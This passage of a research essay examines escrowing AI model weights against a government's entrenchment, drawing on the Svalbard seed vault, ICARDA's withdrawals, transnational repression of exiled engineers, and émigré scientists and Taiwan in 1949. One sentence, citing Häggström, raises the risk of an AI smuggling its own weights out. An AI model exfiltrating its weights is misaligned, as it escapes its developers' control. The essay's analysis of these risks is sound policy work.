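A developer's weights are among its most valuable possessions, and competitors or criminals could use a stolen copy. A company that publicly prepared for its government to become a dictatorship would also offend that government long before anything had happened. Depositing an old model would be less risky, but at the present pace a closed model is better than open-weight models for only about four to seven months. While open-weight releases continue, the escrow would be worth having only if it received each new model around the time of its release, when a leak would harm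 the developer most.

Another objection is that some weights should not survive at all. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic discovers one of its models could do great harm, for example by helping to build biological weapons. The company would then have to shut the model down quickly, and he argues that keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. Although keeping copies in several countries seems to add to this risk, every encrypted copy would become unreadable if three of the five custodians destroyed their shares. The developer would also have to destroy its own unencrypted weights.

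A government that was still democratic could require companies by law to deposit their weights. Companies might accept a legal requirement more readily than a voluntary scheme, since their competitors would have to comply too. But the government would have to agree to let foreigners hold weights that could help its future opponents, which few governments would like.

### How the seed vault works

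The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain, about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. Norway owns it and operates it with two partners. NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, runs it day to day, and the Crop Trust, an international fund for conserving crops, helps pay for it. In June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone*, 2026). They come from 134 institutions (Crop Trust, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*), and each packet contains about 500 seeds on average. The vault keeps them at −18°C, and the surrounding rock and permafrost would keep them frozen even if the power failed.

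The vault is a last resort. Gene banks, which store seeds for plant breeders and researchers, keep their own collections and normally have a copy at another gene bank before sending one to Svalbard. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that depositors still own their seeds and that only they can withdraw them. The staff do not open the boxes.

Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), Norway pays for storage and may not pass the seeds to anyone except the depositor, its legal successor or someone the depositor names. A depositor can make a written request for its seeds at any time, and Norway then has a year to return them. Norway can also end a deposit on a year's notice if its policy on the vault changes. Disputes go to arbitration under Norwegian law.

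These terms would work badly for an escrow against entrenchment. If a national gene bank had made the deposit and a ruler then took over the country, Norway would have to return the seeds to the ruler's officials if they asked. A developer with the same right to withdraw its deposit could be ordered to take back its weights on the first day of a takeover. An escrow for exiles would have to be irrevocable, which would make developers even less willing to use it.

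The vault also took a long time to establish. *Global Ex-Situ Crop Diversity Conservation and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* traces the idea to the early 1980s, but technical, legal and political conditions did not allow it for almost twenty years. The main obstacle was a long dispute between countries over who controls plant genetic material. An international treaty on crop diversity, which came into force in 2004, was in effect a precondition for the vault. Countries have no comparable treaty on model weights.

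### ICARDA's withdrawal

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept one of the world's most important seed collections at Tel Hadya, about 33 kilometres south of Aleppo in Syria. The collection specialised in crops such as wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, and much of it came from the region where farming began. In 2012 it contained 141,052 samples.

ICARDA was among the vault's first depositors. Its head of genetic resources, Zakaria Kehel, told Nature Middle East that it had made the copies as routine insurance, without political instability in mind. By the time war broke out in March 2011, it had sent about 102,000 samples to Svalbard. *Out of Syria* (2020) describes how staff kept the generators running at Tel Hadya and sent another 14,363 samples in three shipments between 2012 and January 2014. That brought the total to 116,476, or 83 percent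 of the collection. If ICARDA had waited for the war to start sending samples, it might have saved only about a tenth of the collection.

Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025) reports that armed opposition groups took over the site in 2012 but that ICARDA's staff kept working there. The last of them had to leave in 2014, and ICARDA lost all access in September 2015. It then made the first withdrawal in the vault's history. The table gives the number of samples sent to its new sites, from ICARDA (2019).

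| Year of withdrawal | To Lebanon | To Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| Total | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Shipping the seeds was cheap. Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from Seed Vault* (2017) puts its contributions to shipments to and from Svalbard in 2015 and 2017 at just over $75,000. Growing the seeds took much more work, because each packet held too few to distribute to breeders. ICARDA had to plant them, harvest new seed, and test, dry and pack it. Some species would have crossed with their neighbours, so the Lebanese site grew them in 240 isolation cages, 200 of which needed bumblebees for pollination.

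From 2016 ICARDA regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. It returned the first 15,420 new samples to Svalbard in 2017 and had returned 81,007 by September 2020. By then it had grown new seed from everything it had withdrawn, though it expected to need until about 2030 to rebuild its full stock.

In March 2026, more than a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, an ICARDA official told SANA, the Syrian state news agency, that looting and destruction had put the Aleppo site out of service and that all the original samples were gone. Because of the copies, no more than 2,000 samples were missing altogether. ICARDA is now working with the new government to restore the gene bank in Syria.

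### Why weights are harder to hold in trust

Seeds and model weights age differently. A frozen seed slowly dies, so someone eventually has to grow a replacement, but a wheat variety from 2008 is still useful to a breeder in 2026, and a newer variety in another country doesn't make it less useful. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly in a few hours, but the model falls further behind newer ones every month.

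Early deposits therefore saved ICARDA, whereas an escrow for weights would depend on late ones. Seeds stored for seven years were as good as recent ones for rebuilding the collection, but a seven-year-old model would be little use against a ruler with the latest AI. If a takeover lasted several years, a frightened or cautious developer might stop making deposits when it began.

Nobody was trying to stop ICARDA from getting its seeds. Ola Westengen, who coordinated the vault's operations at the time, said in Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020) that nobody had smuggled the seeds out of Syria and that "everything was by the book". The war made shipments dangerous, but no government demanded that Norway keep the boxes closed, and returning barley to Morocco did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

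The Svalbard vault's neutrality probably depends on each depositor getting back only what it brought, which lets Norway treat them all alike. NordGen's director, Lene Krøl Andersen, told Kato (2026), in *How the Svalbard seed vault could help protect Africa's food future*, that the vault does not deal with geopolitical disputes and stores Russian, American and Ukrainian seeds side by side. Custodians of model weights could not stay neutral, because they would have to take the weights from a company in one country and give them to opponents of that country's government.

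People put off making backups even when everyone agrees they are harmless. Ukraine's government sent 773 samples to Svalbard in October 2026, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion more than four years earlier. By then it had transferred about 10 percent of the national collection, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* (2026). Ukraine had not neglected the danger, since it had moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country in the meantime. An AI developer with no war nearby and valuable weights to keep secret would have much less reason to hurry.

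ICARDA also had people who could use the seeds it withdrew. Its staff had planned the retrieval before they left Tel Hadya, and they continued working for ICARDA in Lebanon and Morocco, with new laboratories and money from international donors. United Nations bodies still recognised ICARDA as an international gene bank after it moved, so nobody disputed who owned the boxes. Exiled AI engineers would also need an employer, one that wanted them to work for the opposition.

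## Whether exiled researchers could keep working

An engineer has to get out of the entrenched state before she can look for an employer abroad. The state's government has good reason to keep her in, because she knows how its systems work and could teach that to its opponents.

### Getting out

China already restricts foreign travel by some AI researchers. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, carried by The Straits Times, May 2026) reports that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family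 of top AI talent* (2026). Officials could then let an executive attend a conference but keep his children in Beijing to give him a reason to return.

Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people need approval. The evidence for exit bans is firmer. Under public rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The rules also cover people who break technology-export regulations (Pandey, *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, 2026). Ambitious engineers may respond by leaving earlier in their careers. They could then join a reserve, but they would know less about China's best systems.

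The United States has no publicly known approval system of this kind, but an American ruler could adapt existing powers. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. Since October 2022, Americans anywhere in the world have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. If a ruler applied a similar rule to the exiles' data centre, American engineers who had already left could face prosecution for maintaining it.

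In September 2023, Lukashenko stopped Belarusian embassies from renewing passports, so a Belarusian engineer in Warsaw whose passport expires has to risk a trip home or ask Poland for a travel document.

### Where the know-how is

Many AI researchers already live outside both leading countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), uses public evidence such as papers and models to estimate where the top authors and inventors live. The data exclude China. The table shows the six countries with the most top authors and inventors, and each country's net flow (arrivals minus departures, as a twelve-month rolling average).

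| Country | Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | 0.1 |

The twenty other countries in the data have about 303,000 such people between them, more than the United States has. Opponents of an American ruler could therefore recruit most of their staff without getting anyone out of America.

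But very few of those 303,000 have helped train a frontier model. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models on Stanford HAI's list for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of them. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Unpublished know-how leaves a laboratory only when staff leave or someone steals it.

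The net inflow of AI researchers to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI says in its summary that the number of researchers moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017, but its mobility chart shows only net flow, which also falls when more people leave. In either case, more researchers are staying outside the country than before. Canada and Germany, the obvious alternatives, both lost more researchers than they gained in 2025, so researchers are not simply moving there instead.

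### How governments reach people abroad

A government can still reach a researcher who has left the country. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) defines transnational repression as states reaching across borders to repress dissent, and calls it digital transnational repression when they use the internet or related technology. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates hacking and surveillance of activists and journalists.

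The most intrusive tool is spyware, which lets an operator see everything on a phone. In 2018 the Citizen Lab found Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. He had been exchanging encrypted messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones but not on the phone itself, so Saudi intelligence could follow their conversations for months before Khashoggi's murder in Istanbul.

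Stealing an account is simpler. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) tracks two hacking groups and concludes with high confidence that both were working at the Chinese government's request. One used fake login pages to collect passwords from Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. The other tricked journalists into letting an outside app read their email, which it can keep doing even if the victim changes her password. Brown told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists and one of the targets, that the hackers wanted to learn who was talking to its reporters. The first group also targeted Taiwan's chip industry. With an exiled engineer's password, such hackers might reach the reserve's machines as well as her contacts.

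Other methods need little technical skill. *China's transnational interference threatens digital rights globally* (Impiombato and Chang, 2026) mentions an AI-generated harassment campaign against Laura Harth, a human rights researcher in Europe, that came to light in May 2026. Attackers also publish people's private details, which can damage their careers. Hong Kong's police have offered bounties for exiles, and Chinese agents have threatened activists' relatives. An exiled engineer may not be able to get her parents out, so they could still be threatened even if she changes her own phone and address.

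Some governments use force against exiles. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) counts 126 incidents of physical repression abroad in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. The figures come from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up most of the 2025 total. More than half of the incidents happened in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments help one another catch dissidents, and only 14 happened in Europe.

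These numbers leave out hacking and online harassment, and probably most threats to relatives at home. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports that thirty governments were active that year. The counts come from public reporting, so Freedom House thinks they cover only a small fraction of cases.

An AI engineer may be safer than these figures suggest. Gorokhovskaia told AFP that immigration restrictions keep many dissidents close to home, where neighbouring governments may hand them over (*‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025*, The Straits Times, 2026). Rich democracies are more willing to give visas to people with scarce technical skills, so an engineer may be able to settle farther away. But the engineer would still have to travel carefully. In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius to land in Minsk and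 arrested Raman Pratasevich, an opposition journalist on board.

### How targets respond

Deibert summarises interviews that the Citizen Lab conducted for studies published in 2022 and 2024. Many victims withdrew into isolation, too afraid to speak out or meet other members of their diaspora. Some gave up devices, apps or social media because they could no longer tell what was safe. Complaints to the police usually achieved nothing. Some interviewees felt that the host country's security services treated them as possible sources of intelligence, not people who needed help. Engineers who knew how a rival's AI worked could expect even more of this interest from security services.

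Citizen Lab's *Digital Transnational Repression* says that activists may cut ties with people at home to avoid endangering them. Exiles who did this would lose much of what they know about their own country.

The 2024 study covered 85 women human rights defenders from 24 home countries, living in 23 host countries, according to The Living Library's *No Escape*. Interviews like these give a good idea of how repression affects people but cannot show how many of them stop working. Engineers might cope better because they know more about security. But an engineer who doesn't trust her laptop cannot safely log in to a data centre, whereas an activist can still speak at a rally without her smartphone.

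### What AI changes

Watching a whole diaspora used to take a lot of people. If 100,000 exiles each wrote 1,000 words a day online, a government whose staff read 250 words a minute would need about 830 full-time readers to cover it all. The 100 chips in the earlier example could generate up to two billion words a day, and models usually read at least as fast as they write. At that rate, five chips could read everything the exiles wrote. At a tenth of that rate, it would take fifty.

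This covers only public writing, and a government would still need spyware or stolen passwords to read private messages. Deibert cites research showing that language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, which could expose someone who criticised the government years ago. He also says the Citizen Lab has found AI tools in phishing campaigns, which use deceptive messages to steal passwords or gain other access.

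ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) claims that AI has "dramatically escalated" the scale and severity of transnational repression. It is fairly well established that governments and their contractors now use AI against exiles, but not how much money this saves them.

Hacking was cheap even before the latest AI models. In 2024 someone leaked documents from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government customers. Brown and colleagues report that it had charged about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website.

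### Why a small team is an easy target

A ruler could disrupt a reserve by targeting only the engineers who ran it, rather than the whole diaspora. If it cost $55,000 to hack one person thoroughly, hacking 30 engineers would cost $1.65 million, compared with $5.5 billion for 100,000 exiles. The engineers would also be easy to identify, because many have put their names on papers and listed their employers on public profiles.

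Even careful people make mistakes. Suppose that each of the 30 has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a password to a hacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or 79 percent. If any engineer's login gives full control of the cluster, one mistake may be enough to shut it down. The team could reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve important changes.

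Threats could do as much damage as hacking. If only three of the 30 can divide a large model across many chips, a ruler needs to frighten only those three into resigning. A campaign group that lost three volunteers could replace them much more easily.

### What protection has achieved

A small team is also cheaper to protect. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring them to log in with physical security keys. Buying 30 keys would cost an opposition very little. But this is the company's own claim, and the keys don't protect against spyware or intimidation. There is much less evidence on other ways employers protect staff from foreign governments.

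Host governments can help protect exiles when they take a threat seriously. In October 2025 French police and intelligence officers moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safehouses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible assassination plot. Belgium and Costa Rica have warned people that they were in danger. But Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan say that police protect only a very small number of exiles and that the rest have to pay for their own security. A host that valued the reserve might give police protection to the engineers who work on it.

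Official attention doesn't guarantee safety. Britain has trained its police to deal with transnational repression and set up a task force, but in December 2025 a former adviser to Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, was assaulted outside his home there. Roshaan Khattak, a Pakistani postgraduate at Cambridge who studies enforced disappearances, has struggled to get either the university or the police to deal with threats against him. An exiled AI researcher's position would probably be more like Khattak's than like a famous dissident's.

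Courts are slow to act against states that hack dissidents. In 2018 the Citizen Lab discovered that the phones of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident, had been hacked with Pegasus spyware. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay him more than £3 million. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) reports that most victims do not get that far, because foreign states can claim immunity and courts have limited power over people abroad.

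Even if police protect exiles, immigration officials can deport them to the country they fled. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. Permanent residence may therefore protect exiled engineers better than a bodyguard would.

### How long expertise lasts

No one seems to have directly measured how quickly an AI researcher's knowledge goes out of date, but the pace of the field gives a rough idea. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, or three times in two years. At that rate, an engineer who left a frontier laboratory and learned nothing new for two years would need eight times as much compute as her former colleagues to train an equally good model. If she could pick up half of that progress, equivalent to one and a half halvings, from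 papers and open-weight models, she would need 2.8 times as much.

Engineers can keep up the skill of running a finished model for longer. They can practise on a hundred chips, and the makers of the software that runs models publish instructions for each major new one. A team that never tried to train its own frontier model could probably stay competent at this for many years.

A hundred chips would also allow some research. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100, the reserve could train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about 50 minutes, so its engineers could test many ideas at a small scale. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would take about eleven months.

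Small models can be surprisingly good. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting training data carefully. Exiles could work on problems like data selection, but they could not find out which methods help only in very large models.

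Researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to join another developer. Exiles from China could apply to American companies, if those companies trusted them. Exiled opponents of an American ruler would have to look mainly to China, where the best laboratories are a few months behind the American ones, or to smaller developers elsewhere. Working on their employer's models would keep their knowledge current, but might leave them only evenings and weekends for the opposition.

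## Whom exiled talent served in two historical cases

Most of the scientists who fled Nazi Germany found work abroad, and many of them worked on their hosts' weapons during the war. The Chinese Nationalists retreated to Taiwan in 1949 with gold, art treasures and engineers, and they kept control of all three because they also ruled the island. The Nazis lost power and the Chinese Communists did not, but the exiles' own resources did not decide either outcome.

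### Scientists driven out of Germany

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took office, a new law required the state to retire civil servants, including professors, who were "not of Aryan descent". The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. After the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935, the government dismissed these people too.

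Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, identified 1,370 dismissed academics with at least one Jewish grandparent and traced 1,327 of them. By January 1945, 81 percent of these had emigrated, compared with 51 percent of German Jews in general. The Nazis had murdered about 6 percent of the academics or driven them to their deaths. The United States had taken in 473 and Britain 246.

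Krohn's *Emigration 1933–1945/1950* gives a higher total of about 3,000 lost instructors, a quarter of those at German institutions of higher education. This count includes people dismissed for their politics. Krohn writes that American foundations and aid groups had enough money to bring about two-thirds of the 3,000 to the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 473. Becker and colleagues followed individual careers, so their figures are the better guide for Jewish academics.

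Academics who had already left helped their colleagues follow. Richard Courant, a mathematician from Göttingen, went to Cambridge in 1933 and then to New York University, and recommended former colleagues to universities in Britain and the United States. Becker and colleagues estimate that an academic with ten more ties to people who left by the start of 1935 was 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939. Such ties also drew people to the country where their colleagues had settled. A reserve might recruit similarly, with the first engineers abroad vouching for those still at home.

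The hosts considered their own needs when choosing whom to help. According to Krohn, an American emergency committee paid refugees' salaries for several years if a university agreed to take over the cost later. The art historian Walter Cook called Hitler his best friend because "he shakes the tree and I collect the apples". Alvin Johnson, who ran the New School for Social Research in New York, looked for economists who could contribute to Roosevelt's New Deal.

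### What Germany lost and the United States gained

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the damage from the dismissals with the damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, note that his earlier studies found that the scientists who stayed did not become less productive. The departments declined because they hired weaker replacements.

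An exile reserve might likewise suffer more from losing a tenth of its engineers than a tenth of its chips. But unlike German universities, exiles would have no state to rebuild their laboratories, and AI research depends on equipment far more than most science did in 1933.

Moser and colleagues measured what the United States gained in chemistry, where patents are a good record of invention. The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States. The study covers 166 classes of American patents in which at least one of the 535 held a patent. Chemists who had emigrated to the United States held patents in 60 of these classes. The table shows how many patents American inventors obtained per class per year, excluding the émigrés' own.

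| Patent classes | Before 1933 | From 1933 to 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents (60) | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| With patents by other German chemists only (106) | 218.4 | 248.6 |

American patenting rose by 138 patents a year in the émigrés' classes and by about 30 in the others, a difference of about 108. After adjusting for foreign patenting, patent pools and the age of each field, Moser and colleagues put the difference at 75 patents a year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes.

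The émigrés could have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever they later went, since the chemists had not chosen those fields to suit American industry after a Nazi takeover. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), a working version of the same paper, reports a larger increase with this method, of 71 percent. One possible reason is that anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

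The 71 percent estimate is somewhat uncertain because only 13 of the 26 émigrés held American patents, and the yearly estimates become much less precise when the model accounts for each class's earlier trend. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because classes with more émigré patents saw larger increases.

Most of the gain came from Americans new to the émigrés' fields, the majority of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. People who had worked with the émigrés were still patenting in the 1950s, when many of the émigrés were near retirement. The host therefore kept the knowledge whether or not the exiles stayed. An exiled AI engineer who trained her host's staff would pass on her skills in the same way, and the host might then need her less.

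### The bomb projects

Two refugees, Otto Frisch from Austria and Rudolf Peierls from Germany, started the British bomb project. In early 1940 they were at the University of Birmingham, where other physicists were working on radar. That work was too secret for recent immigrants, so they thought about uranium instead. In March they calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The real figure was tens of kilograms, but an aircraft could still carry that. They also warned that such a bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

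The British government set up a committee to study their idea and at first kept both men off it because of their origins. After Peierls objected, the government let them join a technical subcommittee. In 1943 Britain agreed to pool its work with the much larger American project, and Frisch and Peierls moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb.

Émigrés were prominent on the American side from the beginning. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin in 1933, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Becker and colleagues list about forty key scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort, including about a dozen émigrés from Europe. They took the names from Wikipedia, and some of the émigrés, such as Enrico Fermi, had fled countries other than Germany, so the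 count is only a rough indication of how much the project owed to Hitler's dismissals.

Many of the refugees had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, so the refugees' most famous work played no part in removing the government that had driven them out.

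The American government then decided how to use the bomb, and the émigrés who had helped build it disagreed about its use. James Franck, who had resigned from Göttingen in protest at the 1933 law, chaired a group in Chicago that recommended demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land. Fermi sat on a panel of four scientists who told the government they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public surrender terms. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, distrusted Szilard so much that he had agents follow him.

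One refugee, the German communist Klaus Fuchs, did act on his own view of whom the work should benefit. He worked at Los Alamos with the British team and passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. He could do this because he carried the knowledge in his head, but even he used it to serve another government.

Other émigrés contributed more directly to defeating Hitler. Ernst Chain, a biochemist who left Berlin in 1933, helped develop penicillin at Oxford, and Allied armies were using it by 1944. The political theorist Franz Neumann analysed Nazi Germany for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. He knew the country well, but American officials decided what to do with his advice.

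### Who returned to Germany

German exiles never formed a government. Krohn writes that Social Democrats and Communists discussed a common front in 1936 but failed to agree on one. He adds that during the war the British and American governments thought little of the exiles' political organisation and disregarded them. In his account, scholars mostly did better abroad than politicians because they soon stopped expecting to return and settled into their new countries.

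The Allied armies removed the Nazis in 1945, and the occupying powers decided which Germans could hold office. Some exiles gained power this way. Walter Ulbricht had spent the war in Moscow, and the Soviet Union flew him to Germany in the last days of the fighting to help set up a new administration. He later led East Germany, a communist dictatorship that depended on Soviet troops. Willy Brandt returned to the western zones from exile in Scandinavia, but did not become West German chancellor until 1969, after winning an election.

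*Jewish Émigré Mathematicians and Germany* reports that only a minority of those who had fled racial persecution returned to Germany for good after 1945. Few German universities welcomed them, and many Germans regarded them as traitors. The German National Library adds that academics who returned mostly did so later than politicians, because they had built careers abroad and because many were Jews, for whom returning was a very hard decision. Max Born, who had lost his chair at Göttingen in 1933, moved back to Germany in the 1950s after retiring from the University of Edinburgh. Exiled AI researchers might face a similar choice after a decade in Toronto or London, even if they were free to return.

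### The gold that went to Taiwan

In late 1948, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was losing China's civil war to the Communists. According to O'Neill, a British journalist in Shanghai looked out of his hotel window in the early hours of 2 December and saw men carrying heavy boxes from the Bank of China to a ship while soldiers guarded the street. Over the following year, Chiang moved most of the government's gold, along with silver and foreign currency, to Taiwan, which Japan had ruled from 1895 to 1945.

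Part of the gold had recently belonged to the public. In August 1948 the government introduced a new currency and ordered people to exchange their gold for it. By mid-November the central bank had taken in about 1.66 million taels (a traditional Chinese unit of weight) in exchange for notes that were soon almost worthless.

*How one man took China's gold* reports estimates of 3 to 5 million taels for the total shipped. It also cites a 2010 book by Wu Sing-yung that puts the total at over 4 million. Wu's father managed finances for Chiang's government and helped plan the operation. The estimates vary partly because the operation was secret. They also depend on what they include, since some gold went first to Xiamen, a port on the mainland coast, and the government spent part of it on its armies.

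Converting taels to tonnes adds more confusion because the tael had several weights. The table compares the standard mainland tael of 31.25 grams with the 37.2-gram tael that *How one man took China's gold* uses.

| Gold shipped | At 31.25 g per tael | At 37.2 g per tael |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million taels | 94 tonnes | 112 tonnes |
| 4 million taels | 125 tonnes | 149 tonnes |
| 5 million taels | 156 tonnes | 186 tonnes |

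The article converts 3 to 5 million taels into 113.6 to 115.2 tons, which cannot be right because 5 million is about two-thirds more than 3 million. A figure in tonnes is therefore of little use unless it states the weight of the tael used.

Chiang kept control of the gold even when he had no formal right to it. He resigned as president in January 1949, and his successor, Li Zongren, asked for the gold back to pay his troops and steady the currency. The officials guarding it in Taiwan answered to Chiang and did not return it. Chiang's own soldiers held the vault, so he did not need a foreign government to recognise him, as the rival claimants to Venezuela's gold in London did.

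### How the gold supported the currency

Inflation was destroying the value of the mainland's currency and spreading to Taiwan, whose own currency was tied to it. According to Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, Chiang accepted a proposal to shield the island from this inflation. In June 1949 the authorities replaced the old Taiwan dollar with the New Taiwan dollar at a rate of 40,000 to one.

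Taiwan Today explains that the government limited the new notes to NT$200 million and set aside 800,000 ounces of gold to back them. At the official price of NT$280 an ounce, the gold was worth NT$224 million, 12 percent more than the limit. If the government had shipped about 4 million taels of gold, this reserve used only a fifth of it. The government also offered savings accounts redeemable in gold, which gave people a reason to deposit their notes instead of spending them.

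The gold did not end inflation on its own. Prices kept rising, and in 1950 the government issued notes beyond the original limit. It also offered savers 7 percent interest a month. American aid became large in 1951 and averaged about $100 million a year until 1965. Gold probably mattered most in the first two years, when the government had little else that people trusted.

Taipei Times (2024) puts Taiwan's gold reserve at about 422 tonnes, of which 410 back the currency. Even the highest estimate in the table is less than half that amount, so the central bank must have acquired most of its present gold later. Unlike a stored AI model, an ounce of gold from 1949 is worth as much as a new one.

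### The engineers who left and those who stayed

Between one and two million people moved from the mainland to Taiwan around 1949, joining about six million islanders. Soldiers were the largest group. Officials, teachers and engineers came too, but most of China's leading specialists did not. Of the first 81 members of Academia Sinica, elected in 1948, about 60 stayed on the mainland, only about ten went to Taiwan, and the rest went elsewhere.

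The National Resources Commission, which ran much of China's heavy industry, split in a similar way. Its chairman, Sun Yueqi, refused Chiang's order to ship factories from Nanjing to Taiwan and encouraged his staff to stay. Most of the engineers did, and many later worked for the new Communist government. A ruler who takes over a country may therefore end up with more of its experts than the exiles do, especially if those experts care more about their factories than about who governs.

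A few engineers still had a large effect on Taiwan. The commission had been sending people there since Japan's surrender in 1945 to take over power stations, sugar mills, refineries and other works from their Japanese owners. One was Sun Yun-suan, an electrical engineer trained at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power company. He helped restore the island's bombed power system after the Japanese technicians went home, and later ran the state electricity company. Li Kwoh-ting, a physicist who had studied at Cambridge, came in 1948 to work at a shipyard and became one of the main planners of Taiwan's export industries.

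In 1973, when Sun was economics minister, the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and trained a generation of local engineers. The chipmaker TSMC grew out of the institute in 1987. Like the chemists in the United States, the mainland engineers had their largest effect through the people they trained.

They had help building Taiwan's industry. Japan had left railways, power stations and widespread primary schooling, American aid paid for imported machinery, and local families started most of the small firms that produced for export. Sun Yun-suan arrived before the retreat, so Taiwan would have had his help, at least for a time, even if the Nationalists had won the war.

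### The Palace Museum crates

The Palace Museum in Beijing held the art collection of China's emperors. In 1933 its curators packed about 13,500 crates and moved them south to keep them from the invading Japanese. Between December 1948 and February 1949, three ships took 2,972 of these crates from Nanjing to Taiwan. That was only 22 percent of the crates, but the curators had picked many of the finest paintings, bronzes and porcelain.

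The Nationalists used these objects, which had no direct military or economic use, to support their claim that they were still the legitimate government of all China and the guardians of its culture. Some of the best pieces toured five American museums in 1961 and 1962, and a large new museum opened in Taipei in 1965. The claim became easier to make after 1966, when Red Guards on the mainland began destroying temples and antiques during the Cultural Revolution.

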